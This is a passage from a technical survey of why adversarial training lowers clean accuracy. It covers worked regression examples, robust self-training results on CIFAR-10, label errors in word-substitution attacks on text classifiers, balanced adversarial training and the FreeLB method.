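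Many sets of weights fit this one example. The training method finds the one with the lowest sum of squares, which is $(0,0,c)$. Only the first weight is wrong, by 1. If the features are uncorrelated and $\lambda_i$ is the average squared value of feature $i$ in ordinary inputs, the clean error (here the mean squared error) is $\lambda_1$.

Now add the input $(1,1,0)$ with its correct answer, 1. If $c=1$, both inputs have the same correct answer, so the new one could be a "paraphrase" of the old one. The weights must now also satisfy $\theta_1+\theta_2=1$, and the smallest solution splits the 1 equally, giving $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,c)$. The first weight has improved, but the second, which was correct before, is now wrong by a half:

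$$\text{clean error: }\quad \lambda_1\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{4}$$

The error increases whenever $\lambda_2>3\lambda_1$. With $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=9$, it rises from 1 to 2.5, even though the added label is correct and some linear model has no error. The added example fixes the sum of the first two weights at 1 but not how that sum is divided between them, and the method divides it badly because it favors small weights.

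The general theorem has the same structure. Take the part of the true weights that the original examples leave undetermined. The added examples determine a part $v$ of it and leave a part $w$ open. Then

$$\text{fall in clean error}=v^{\top}\Sigma v+2\,w^{\top}\Sigma v$$

where the matrix $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]$ records how much each direction matters for ordinary inputs. The first term is the benefit of learning $v$ and is never negative. The second can be negative, because fitting $v$ may upset predictions that also depend on $w$. In the example, $v=(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ and $w=(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,0)$, so the terms are 2.5 and −4, and augmentation makes the error worse by 1.5.

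Raghunathan and colleagues list three conditions, each of which is enough to make augmentation safe:

- All directions matter equally, so $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix.
- The original and added examples together determine every weight, so $w=0$.
- There is only one added example, and it lies along an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. In the example above, $(1,0,0)$ would qualify.

If the linear model's result roughly holds for text, which is a guess, many varied paraphrases should be less likely to reduce clean accuracy than a few similar ones, because they leave less of the model undetermined.

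A second example is more like real augmentation. The correct answer is the input rounded down, so the true function is a staircase, and nearly all inputs are whole numbers. If the training inputs are 0 to 4, the smoothest curve through them is a straight line, which also gives the right answers for 5, 6 and 7. Augmentation then adds the points just to the right of each training input, with the same answers. The curve now has to be flat just after 4, and it is smoothest if it stays flat, so it predicts 4 for an input of 9. In one version of this problem, the ratio of the clean error with augmentation to the clean error without it grows at least as fast as the square of the number of steps.

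Both examples work only if the true function is more complicated than the one normal training produces. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in their setting, any large rise in clean error requires true weights sufficiently larger than the normally trained ones.

### What happens with more training data

If this explanation is right, the drop in clean accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on all of CIFAR-10 and on subsets as small as one fortieth of it, and the gap in clean accuracy between normal and adversarial training shrank with more data. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), an earlier version of this work, extrapolates the trend to predict that more data should eliminate the trade-off on CIFAR-10.

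The gap in clean accuracy between normal and adversarial training had not disappeared at the full 50,000 images. With pixel changes of up to 2/255, clean accuracy was 94.6% after normal training and 92.7% after adversarial training. The narrowing of the gap with more data also conflicts with the finding of Tsipras and colleagues that adversarial training helped clean accuracy on small datasets and hurt it on large ones. A theoretical result by Min and co-authors, which Raghunathan and colleagues describe, might explain both findings. Under a weak attack, the gap first widens with more data, then narrows and vanishes. Under a strong attack, it remains even with unlimited data, because the changes are large enough to alter the correct answer. The experiment by Tsipras and colleagues could fall in the widening phase of the weak-attack case and the 50,000-image experiment in the narrowing phase,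 but Min and co-authors tested their predictions only in simulations.

More direct evidence shows that adversarially trained networks generalise poorly. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) reports a CIFAR-10 network that classified all its training images correctly, even under attack, but only 47% of attacked test images. Yang and colleagues also found a large gap between training and test accuracy on clean images. Their network scored 100% on training images and 93.8% on test images after normal training, compared with 99.8% and 83.5% after adversarial training.

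When data are very scarce, adversarial training can reduce robust accuracy. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) splits robust error into clean error and susceptibility to attack, much as TRADES does. With few examples, adversarial training slightly lowered susceptibility but raised clean error by more. With enough examples, it improved robust accuracy.

The training method matters as well as the amount of data. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. On the house numbers, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES (with $\beta=3$) from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. It also raised the clean accuracy of normal training from 95.9% to 96.7%, so the gap in clean accuracy between normal training and TRADES shrank from 4.0 points to 2.6. The gains were smaller on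 CIFAR-10, where dropout raised the clean accuracy of standard adversarial training by 1.7 points but lowered its robust accuracy by 0.4.

### Robust self-training

In the regression example, the method went wrong because it treated the first two weights alike, although the second feature was much larger in ordinary inputs. Unlabelled inputs are enough to reveal that difference. Robust self-training, which several groups proposed in 2019, makes use of them in two steps:

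1. Train a model normally on the labelled data.
2. Use that model to label a large set of unlabelled inputs. Then train a new model on both sets, with clean and modified versions of each input.

For linear regression, Raghunathan and colleagues analysed a version of the second step that considers only weights that fit the labelled data and give the same prediction for every modified version of an input. From these, it chooses the weights whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the first model's.

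In the example with $c=1$, the first model's weights are $(0,0,1)$. The new weights must satisfy $\theta_1+\theta_2=1$, and the method minimises $\lambda_1\theta_1^2+\lambda_2\theta_2^2$. With $\lambda_1=1$ and $\lambda_2=9$, this gives $(0.9,\,0.1,\,1)$, because weight on the second feature would change the predictions much more. The clean error is 0.1, compared with 1 for normal training and 2.5 for simple augmentation. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the clean error in this setting never exceeds that of the first model, and that the robust error equals the clean error. The proof assumes noiseless labels and unlimited unlabelled data.

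They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images and pixel changes of up to 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Normal self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Consistency loss on unlabelled images | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | 91.8% | 58.5% |
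| Robust self-training, TRADES | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training reduced adversarial training's drop in clean accuracy from 7.9 points to 3.4 and raised robust accuracy by 12.7 points. The 3.4-point figure is a little generous because normal training can use the unlabelled images too. Compared with normal self-training, the drop is 4.6 points. The consistency loss alone did not improve clean accuracy, so the first model's labels seem to be essential.

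The unlabelled images also seem essential. Yang and colleagues tested a version of robust self-training that used only labelled data, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.9% to 85.1%, compared with 93.8% for normal training.

With smaller changes to the image, of at most 2/255, robust self-training eliminated the drop in clean accuracy. It reached 95.2% clean accuracy, compared with 94.6% for normal training, and 83.5% robust accuracy, compared with 77.9% for adversarial training. Training against rotations and shifts of the image caused no drop, even without self-training. Training on the worst of ten random transformations gave 95.0% clean accuracy, compared with 94.6% for normal training, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

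Raghunathan and colleagues left open whether enough unlabelled data could remove the trade-off completely. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust image classifiers from a public leaderboard, the newest from 2024, with normally trained networks of the same or a similar design. No method had consistently removed the trade-off by then. The robust classifiers' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. These figures are rough because the normally trained networks came from other projects with other training recipes, and about half the matches were only approximate.

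CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so the limited-data view predicts its larger drop. However, its classes are also more alike, which would make a conflict in the data more likely. Progress over time is clearer evidence for the view. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the older adversarial training, which means much of the early loss was avoidable.

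### Models that are too simple

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, also assumes that robust classifiers exist, since people seem to be robust. He suggests, however, that current models may be too simple to match such classifiers. If so, more data would not help.

In Nakkiran's first example, each of $n$ numbers in the input equals the label ($+1$ or $-1$) with probability 0.51 and the opposite value otherwise. An attacker can change every number by up to 0.5. With $n=40{,}000$, the sign of the sum matches the label about 99.997% of the time. But the sum is typically only about 800 away from zero, and the attacker can shift it by 20,000. Rounding each number to $+1$ or $-1$ before adding undoes the attack, so a classifier that rounds is about 99.997% accurate with or without the attack.

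A linear classifier cannot round. It can use a single number and get 51% on both measures, or add up more numbers and become more accurate but easier to attack. With 101 numbers, clean accuracy is about 58% and robust accuracy is practically zero. For classifiers that add up some subset of the numbers, Nakkiran proved that

$$\text{robust error}+(\text{clean error})^{\gamma}\ge 1$$

for some constant $\gamma>0$. As the clean error approaches 0, the robust error approaches 1. The trade-off looks much like the one that Tsipras and colleagues proved, but it belongs to the linear classifiers and not to the data.

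Rounding adds little to a classifier, so Nakkiran gave a second example in which robustness takes exponentially more computation. The input contains a string of bits and a faint hint of the label, and the label is a function of the bits that is extremely hard to compute. A normal classifier uses the hint, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier must compute the function.

Raghunathan and colleagues object that modern networks are not simple in this sense, since they can fit even randomly labelled data. The large CIFAR-10 networks that fit nearly all their training images under attack support this objection. Smaller networks, however, can fail to fit their training data. Yang and colleagues trained two networks of different sizes on the same handwritten digits. With the strongest TRADES setting, the smaller network's clean accuracy was 97.5%, against 99.2% with normal training.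 Its accuracy on its training images was also only 97.5%, so it was failing to fit them. The larger network's clean accuracy was 99.6%, against 99.5% with normal training, and its robust accuracy was 98.7%, compared with 93.7% for the smaller one. Raghunathan and colleagues also found that their smaller CIFAR-10 network could fit attacked training images only for changes of up to 2/255.

A large enough network may still learn a boundary that is too simple. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) describes three small networks trained normally on a toy problem with two classes. All three learned boundaries much simpler than robustness required, and a classifier that copied the label of the nearest training example was far more robust. The training method caused this problem, since the networks could represent a better boundary.

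### How far a robust boundary moves from the ideal one

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, worked out what happens when the classifier can be as complex as it likes. For a task with two labels, they allow any region of the input space to be the region where the classifier answers "yes". The ideal region for clean accuracy, $A_0$, contains the inputs for which "yes" is the more probable label. The region $A_\varepsilon$ minimises the robust error against an attacker who can move each input by up to $\varepsilon$. Within any bounded part of the space,

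$$d_H(A_\varepsilon,A_0)\le\begin{cases}C\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the boundary of } A_0 \text{ may have corners}\\ C\,\varepsilon & \text{if it is smooth}\end{cases}$$

The Hausdorff distance $d_H$ between two regions is the greatest distance from any point in either region to the other region. The constant $C$ depends on the data but not on $\varepsilon$.

The square root comes from the boundary's corners. Inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary are open to attack, so the robust error includes a penalty of roughly $\varepsilon$ times the boundary's length. Cutting a corner back by a distance $r$ shortens the boundary and lowers this penalty by about $\varepsilon r$, but it also misclassifies the inputs in the corner. In two dimensions, the corner's area is about $r^2$, and one label is more probable than the other there by a small amount proportional to $r$, so the misclassification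 adds about $r^3$ to the error. The decrease and the increase balance when $r$ is about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

*Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (Morris and Murray, 2024) had already shown that the two boundaries converge as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but its bound, of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ in $d$ dimensions, was of little use for real data. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$ is 0.9985 when $\varepsilon=0.01$, while $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.1. The new theorem requires the probabilities of the two labels to vary smoothly near the boundary and to separate at a steady rate on either side of it.

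This supports Nakkiran's suggestion that flexible classifiers can avoid a severe trade-off, at least for small attacks. It is also consistent with Kumano's proof that some clean accuracy is lost at every attack size, because the bound allows a small loss. But the bound may be too loose to be useful at realistic attack sizes. For the usual CIFAR-10 attack size of 0.031, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 0.18, and Yang and colleagues found images with different labels only 0.21 apart.

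The distance between boundaries also does not determine how much test accuracy changes. The two classifiers disagree only on inputs that lie between their boundaries, so a small shift through a region with many inputs can change more predictions than a large shift through a region with few. The theorem does not give the change in accuracy in percentage points.

Morris and colleagues also proved a version for finite training sets, but the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, $d$. For a smooth boundary, it needs roughly $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ examples, which is $10^{20}$ when $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $d=10$. That many examples guarantee the result, and data with more structure may need far fewer, but the theorem cannot show that any existing dataset is large enough. For text, the theorem applies at most to changes in the word vectors.

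## The view that wrongly labelled paraphrases cause the cost

In Raghunathan and colleagues' examples, the added data was harmful even though every label was correct. A more obvious problem with generated text is that some of its labels are wrong. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million attacked texts, gives an example from a set of film reviews. The sentence "the acting is amateurish" was labelled "negative". A word-substitution attack called IGA changed it to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the classifier changed its answer to "positive". The usual scoring counts this as a successful attack, even though the classifier was right both times. Adversarial training would add the new sentence with the old label, so the model would learn to treat enthusiastic acting as negative and do worse on ordinary reviews that mention it.

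### How false labels get into the training set

Suppose a training set has $N$ inputs, a generator writes $k$ paraphrases of each, and a share $q$ of the paraphrases no longer fits the original label. If the original labels are all correct, the share of false labels in the combined set is

$$\frac{kq}{1+k}$$

With 10,000 questions, three paraphrases of each and $q=5\%$, 1,500 of the 40,000 examples (3.75%) have false labels. A meaning check that catches 80% of the bad paraphrases and discards 10% of the good ones reduces this to 300 of 35,950 (0.8%).

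If the errors are spread evenly, a 3.75% error rate may do little harm, because a classifier with plenty of data learns the majority label for each kind of text. Errors that cluster are worse. Suppose 100 training reviews mention enthusiastic acting, all of them positive, and the generator replaces "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" when paraphrasing 150 negative reviews. Then 60% of the examples with that phrase are labelled negative, and the model learns to associate it with negative reviews, even though the mislabelled examples are a tiny fraction of the training set.

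Adversarial search makes false labels more common because it keeps the texts that change the classifier's prediction, and a real change of meaning very reliably does that. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate rewordings really change the correct label, and a good classifier changes its prediction on 45 of them. It also wrongly changes its prediction on 5% of the 950 harmless rewordings, or about 48. Nearly half of the "successful attacks" then have a false label, compared with 5% of the candidates. If training cuts the mistakes on harmless rewordings to 1%, that share rises to 83%, so the training data get worse as the model improves. A paraphrase generator trained to make a model fail, like the one in *Hallucination-R1*, could have the same problem.

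Many attacks also stop at the first change that flips the prediction. The resulting texts tend to lie just past the classifier's decision boundary, where a few wrong labels can easily move the boundary.

### How often word substitutions change the label

In the largest survey of readers, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to judge film and service reviews, some modified by one of nine word-substitution attacks. Participants agreed with the dataset's label 88.8% of the time for unmodified reviews, but only 71.9% of the time for modified ones.

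People disagreed with 28% of the labels on attacked reviews, but they also disagreed with 11% of the labels on unmodified reviews, so the 28% can't be taken as the share of false labels. If they made mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of text, the attacks changed the correct label in about 22% of cases. Adding one attacked copy of every training text would then make about 11% of the combined labels false. The true figure may be lower, because clumsy substitutions can make a review harder to judge without reversing its opinion.

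The results varied widely by attack. Participants gave the original label to 87.5% of the reviews modified by IGA, the attack that produced the "enthusiastic" example, and to 85.9% of those modified by TextFooler. The TextFooler rate was not significantly different from the rate for unmodified reviews. For reviews modified by BAE or CLARE, the rate was only 55.4%, which is little better than guessing. BAE and CLARE take their replacement words from a language model's suggestions for a gap in the sentence. For "the acting is ___", the suggestions may include "great" or "terrible", because both fit.

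Asthana and colleagues found higher rates of label change. Five crowd workers rated each of 5,581 attacked texts, and the original label still applied to 67.6% of them. The figure was about 81% for abusive comments but only 48% to 52% for sentiment. One likely reason is that the sentiment of a film review can depend on a single adjective, while an abusive comment often contains several abusive words. Sentiment texts were also counted as changed if their median rating was neutral, so the changed texts include some that became unclear as well as some that reversed their meaning.

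Papers that introduce attacks have reported better results. Jin and colleagues found that people gave the original and the TextFooler version the same label for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs from an inference task. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), human accuracy on 100 attacked IMDB reviews was only 2% lower than on the originals. These reviews are long, so a few substitutions leave most of the evidence for the label in place.

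Whether an attack preserves a text's full meaning is a stricter question, and the answer depends on how researchers ask it. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) criticises earlier studies for asking people whether two texts were similar. It recommends asking them whether the changes preserve the meaning, and accepting a text only if the average answer is at least "agree".

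Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked raters whether individual word substitutions preserved the meaning. Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions shown in context scored above "somewhat agree". Most attacks change several words, and if each change has a 24% chance of being acceptable, three changes will all be acceptable only 1.4% of the time. The researchers estimated that 96% to 99% of successful attacks by four methods fail to preserve the meaning, after accounting for how many words each attack changed.

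That does not make 96% of the labels false. An altered text is mislabelled only if its correct label changes, and a review can lose a shade of meaning and still be negative. Hauser and colleagues also trained BERT on each batch of texts together with a copy in which they had replaced up to 40% of the words. They chose the words that mattered most to the prediction and deliberately favoured less similar replacements. Training on so much badly paraphrased text barely changed clean accuracy, which went from 94.6% to 94.8% on news topics and from 97.3% to 97.1% on Yelp reviews. TextFooler's success rate fell from 85% to 52% on the news and from 90% to 30% on the reviews.

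### How often language models change the meaning

Paraphrases written by large language models seem to be much more faithful, at least after filtering. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four benchmarks. They discarded rewordings that were too close to the original wording, and then applied two meaning checks. GPT-4.1-mini had to judge that both versions asked for the same information, and a smaller model had to find that each version implied the other. Five annotators then judged about 1,250 pairs, and their verdicts agreed with the filter's as follows:

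| Benchmark | Type of question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | common misconceptions | 98.0% |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 96.9% |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 94.6% |
| GSM8K | school mathematics in words | 92.4% |

The paper's wording suggests that the annotators saw only paraphrases that had passed the filter. If so, 2% to 8% of the accepted paraphrases had changed the original meaning. At the GSM8K rate, up to 5.7% of the training labels would be wrong with three paraphrases per problem. Requiring a second language model to approve each paraphrase raised agreement on GSM8K to about 97.7%, but it reduced the average number of paraphrases per problem from 8.4 to 7.3 with one model as the second judge and to 4.4 with another.

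The remaining errors can be subtle. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) gives an example from a multiple-choice question about which two terms describe weather. The paraphrase changed the option "wind direction and amount of erosion" to "how much erosion occurs and which way the wind blows". The content is the same, but the option no longer consists of two terms, so it doesn't properly answer the question.

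Some types of rewording are harder than others. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 for specific changes, and people checked 4,452 of the results. When asked to switch between active and passive voice, GPT-4o produced valid paraphrases only 33% of the time and DeepSeek 39%. A valid paraphrase had to follow the instruction exactly and sound natural as well as keep the meaning, and most of the failures in this task were failures to follow the instruction, so these figures don't show how often the meaning changed. Annotators also judged fewer than half of the voice changes accepted by the paper's own automatic filter to be valid, which is a greater concern for anyone who relies on such filters.

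Large paraphrase collections often get less checking than this. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, generated 264,761 paraphrases with GPT-4o mini and left manual checks to future work. As one sign of quality, they note that 34 models averaged 54% accuracy on both the first and the fifth paraphrase of each question. The averages would also match if the first and fifth paraphrases were faulty equally often.

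A recent comparison of augmentation methods suggests that faithful labels matter, though the evidence is mixed. Inoshita (2026), in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, tested eleven ways of doubling training sets of 5,000 texts. On a task with 28 emotions, some very rare, paraphrases from a language model raised macro F1, which weights rare and common classes equally, from 0.182 to 0.237. A method that only reuses real training texts from the same class, and so cannot introduce new label errors, raised it to 0.292.

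Inoshita attributes the difference to that guarantee. However, back-translation and random word edits offer no such guarantee, and both scored 0.277. The language model's paraphrases also did better than no augmentation, so any wrong labels reduced a gain rather than causing a loss. On SST-2, a nearly balanced set of film-review sentences, the paraphrases raised the score only from 0.874 to 0.879.

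### The experiment with "friendly" adversarial data

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) reported a much larger effect in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*. They attacked a BERT classifier on SST-2 and trained a new BERT only on the attacked sentences, with the original labels. The new model learned these sentences almost perfectly, but its test accuracy was only about 15%. They then undid the last word change in each sentence, so that the first classifier labelled it correctly again. Training on these "friendly" sentences gave a test accuracy of about 93%. They concluded that adversarial examples become extremely harmful once they cross the decision boundary.

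The 15% is the accuracy on unmodified sentences of a model fine-tuned only on attacked ones. When Zhu and colleagues mixed the attacked sentences with the original training set, as people normally do, clean accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 92.4% for normal training, a difference of about two sentences out of 872. On IMDB reviews, the same mixture raised clean accuracy from 91.2% to 91.4%.

Random label errors would not explain an accuracy as low as 15% either. SST-2 has two classes, so guessing gives about 50%, and a model that scores 15% must have learned something systematic. The attack had selected sentences that the first classifier got wrong, at least according to the original labels, so the new model could fit them by learning to contradict that classifier. A model that always contradicted a classifier with 92.4% accuracy would score 7.6%.

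A model can learn reversed cues even when every label is correct. In the data distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack reverses how the weak features correlate with the label. A model trained only on attacked inputs would learn the reversed correlation and then classify fewer than 1% of clean inputs correctly. The 15% may therefore be due more to reversed cues than to wrong labels.

The boundary in this experiment is also set by the first classifier, not by human readers. Some sentences that cross it have changed their meaning, like the one about enthusiastic acting, but others keep the original meaning, and a model can learn robustness from these. The friendly method pulls both kinds back, so its results cannot show which kind reduced clean accuracy. If an attack needed only one substitution, undoing the last change restores the original sentence, so part of the friendly set may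 be ordinary training data. A better test would compare two equally large sets of successful attacks, one with every label confirmed by people and one without this check.

A less prominent comparison in the same paper gives better support for keeping examples on the right side of the boundary. Zhu and colleagues combined both kinds of generated sentence with FreeLB++, a form of adversarial training that perturbs word vectors. They measured robust accuracy with an attack called TextBugger, which changes both words and characters:

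| Training data for FreeLB++ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 93.4% | 47.4% |
| Original and attacked sentences | 90.9% | 51.5% |
| Original and friendly sentences | 92.7% | 53.8% |

Here the friendly sentences do better than the attacked ones on both measures, with clean accuracy higher by 1.8 points, or about 16 sentences. This may be because the vector perturbations push sentences that have already crossed the boundary further from their original meaning.

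### Fickle and obstinate errors

A model can also become too stable. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, distinguish two kinds of error. Let $f$ be the model, $O(x)$ the correct label of $x$, and $x'$ a slightly modified version of an input that the model gets right:

$$\text{fickle: } f(x')\ne f(x)\ \text{ but }\ O(x')=O(x),\qquad \text{obstinate: } f(x')=f(x)\ \text{ but }\ O(x')\ne O(x)$$

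A model makes a fickle error if it changes its answer when it shouldn't, and an obstinate error if it keeps its answer when it should change. Robust accuracy does not count obstinate errors, because its perturbation set contains only changes that keep the label the same. The chest X-ray model that learned to answer "Yes" to everything made no fickle errors, because its answer never changed.

Chen and colleagues tested whether training against fickle errors causes obstinate ones. They trained models with SAFER, which randomly replaces words with near neighbours in a table of word vectors throughout training. One task was natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other was to decide whether two questions are duplicates. To test for fickle errors, they let an attacker replace any number of words with supposed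 synonyms. To test for obstinate errors, they let the attacker replace one word with an antonym, and the attack succeeded if the model kept its old answer. They left out of the antonym test pairs whose label was unlikely to change, such as questions that were already different.

These are the results for natural language inference, including the remedy that they propose:

| Model and training | Clean accuracy | Synonym attacks that succeed | Antonym attacks that succeed |
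|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, normal | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| BERT, SAFER | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| BERT, balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |
| RoBERTa, normal | 87.7% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 86.2% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| RoBERTa, balanced | 87.4% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

SAFER made both models much less sensitive to synonyms and more likely to ignore antonyms. BERT's clean accuracy hardly changed, so measuring only clean and robust accuracy would not have revealed the problem with antonyms.

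False labels could contribute to this. Word vectors reflect the contexts in which words appear, so a near neighbour need not be a synonym. Chen and colleagues mention that "race" in "the whole race of human kind" could become "competition". But their main explanation works even if every synonym is perfect. Suppose that swapping in a harmless synonym moves the model's representation of a sentence by 0.3, while swapping in an antonym moves it by only 0.2. A model that learns to give the same answer everywhere within 0.3 of the original sentence will also give that answer when the antonym is swapped in.

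Their remedy is to change these distances. For each training input $x$, balanced adversarial training generates a version $x_s$ with synonyms and a version $x_a$ with an antonym. It then adds this term to the normal loss:

$$\lambda\,\max\big(0,\; d(x,x_s)+m-d(x,x_a)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the model's internal representations of two texts, $m$ is a margin, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the term. The term pulls the synonym version closer and pushes the antonym version away. With the distances from the example and the margin of 1 that worked best, the term equals 1.1. Moving the synonym version to 0.1 and the antonym version to 0.8 would lower it to 0.3.

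For BERT, this cut the success rate of antonym attacks from 57.5% to 34.3% without lowering clean accuracy. But it gave weaker protection against synonym attacks, which succeeded 25.7% of the time, compared with 10.6% under SAFER.

The two kinds of error don't always conflict. On duplicate questions, SAFER raised BERT's antonym error rate from 44.9% to 50.1%, but Yoo and Qi's A2T lowered it to 36.3% while also reducing synonym errors. When the attacker added or removed a "not", SAFER increased obstinate errors on duplicate questions but had no clear effect on inference. Some answers counted as obstinate errors are correct. For example, changing "great" to "bad" in "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" doesn't affect whether the sentence implies that we should do something outdoors.

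### Why false labels cannot be the whole explanation

Correctly labelled data can also make a model worse on clean inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues showed this in a regression example and in a CIFAR-10 experiment with pixel changes too small to alter the label.

If false labels were the main cause, the loss should also be largest where they are most common, but the results so far show no such pattern. Word-substitution attacks on text produce many false labels, yet adding attacked sentences to the original training set lowered BERT's clean accuracy by 0.2 points on SST-2 and not at all on IMDB, compared with a 1.9-point drop from adversarial training on those images. This comparison is rough, because the image and text experiments used different networks, tasks and attacks. The small loss on text may also depend on keeping the original sentences in the training set, where their correct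 labels can outweigh the false ones.

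## The view that the cost depends on the kind of perturbation

On this view, the trade-off depends on how adversarial training changes the input. Training with small changes to a language model's word vectors makes its output smoother, which often raises clean accuracy. Training with word substitutions tends to lower clean accuracy a little, and training a model to withstand every combination of substitutions lowers it a lot.

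### Adversarial training to reduce overfitting

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed word vectors to make a text classifier more accurate on ordinary text. They did not propose the method as a defence, since the perturbed vectors match no real words and an attacker normally has no access to the vectors anyway. Each training step works as follows:

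1. Rescale the word vectors so that each component has mean 0 and variance 1 over the training text. Otherwise the model could make any perturbation negligible by learning very large vectors.
2. Join the vectors of the text into one long vector $s$, and compute the gradient $g$ of the log-probability that the model gives to the correct label.
3. Take one step of length $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers this probability fastest:

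$$r=-\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2},\qquad g=\nabla_s\log p(y\mid s;\theta)$$

4. Add the loss on $s+r$ to the normal loss and update the model.

A variant called virtual adversarial training instead adds a consistency loss between the original and perturbed text, so it can also use unlabelled text.

Miyato and colleagues used an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, and first trained it as a language model. These are its clean accuracies:

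| Training | IMDB reviews | Electronics reviews | News topics | Rotten Tomatoes sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92.61% | 93.76% | 92.60% | 82.1% |
| Adversarial | 93.79% | 94.39% | 92.88% | 83.2% |
| Virtual adversarial | 94.09% | 94.46% | 92.95% | 80.9% |
| Both | 93.91% | 94.60% | 93.03% | 83.4% |

Accuracy fell only on Rotten Tomatoes, which had fewer than 10,000 short labelled sentences and almost 8 million unlabelled reviews. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the consistency loss on the unlabelled text overwhelmed the loss on the labels, so the model became stable at the expense of accuracy. The chest X-ray model that always answered "Yes" was a more extreme failure with the same cause.

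A linear model shows why such training can help. Suppose the model predicts $\theta^\top s$ and the consistency loss is the squared difference between its two outputs. The worst perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ then gives

$$\max_{\lVert r\rVert\le\varepsilon}\big(\theta^\top(s+r)-\theta^\top s\big)^2=\varepsilon^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Adding this penalty on the squared weights to the squared error gives ridge regression, a standard way to reduce overfitting by shrinking the weights towards zero. Altinisik and colleagues analyse a one-dimensional case with a fixed perturbation $\delta$. If the average of $x^2$ is 1 and $\delta=0.3$, the fitted weight is divided by 1.09, so 0.50 becomes about 0.46. Shrinking reduces errors from fitting noise in a small training set, but it also understates real relationships. A small perturbation can therefore raise clean accuracy while a large one lowers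 it.

Random noise helps much less than adversarial perturbation. In the linear model, a random perturbation of the same length gives an average penalty of $\varepsilon^2\lVert\theta\rVert^2/D$, where $D$ is the number of components in $s$, about 61,000 for an average IMDB review in this experiment. Real networks are not linear, and noise did raise clean accuracy on IMDB to 92.80%, or 93.22% with unlabelled reviews, but every adversarial version did better.

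Adversarial training also changed the word vectors. A language model gives "good" and "bad" similar vectors because they fit into the same sentences. After normal training, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", but adversarial training moved it to 19th place. If every point within a certain distance of a positive review must count as positive, the negative version of that review must lie outside that distance. SAFER, which trains on supposed synonyms, instead made models more likely to ignore antonyms.

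### FreeLB, which trains on every step of the search

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, brought this kind of training to BERT and other pretrained transformers. With projected gradient descent, a search of $K$ steps needs $K$ passes through the network, and the model then trains only on the end point. But each of those passes can also supply a gradient for the model's parameters at almost no extra cost. FreeLB uses these gradients:

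1. Start from a small random change $\delta_0$ to the word vectors.
2. Compute the loss on the perturbed vectors, with its gradients for both the parameters and the perturbation.
3. Add $1/K$ of the parameter gradient to a running total.
4. Move the perturbation a fixed distance along its own gradient, and scale it back if its length exceeds $\varepsilon$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been $K$ rounds, then update the parameters once with the running total.

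The model therefore minimises the average loss over the whole path of the search:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1}L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),y\big)$$

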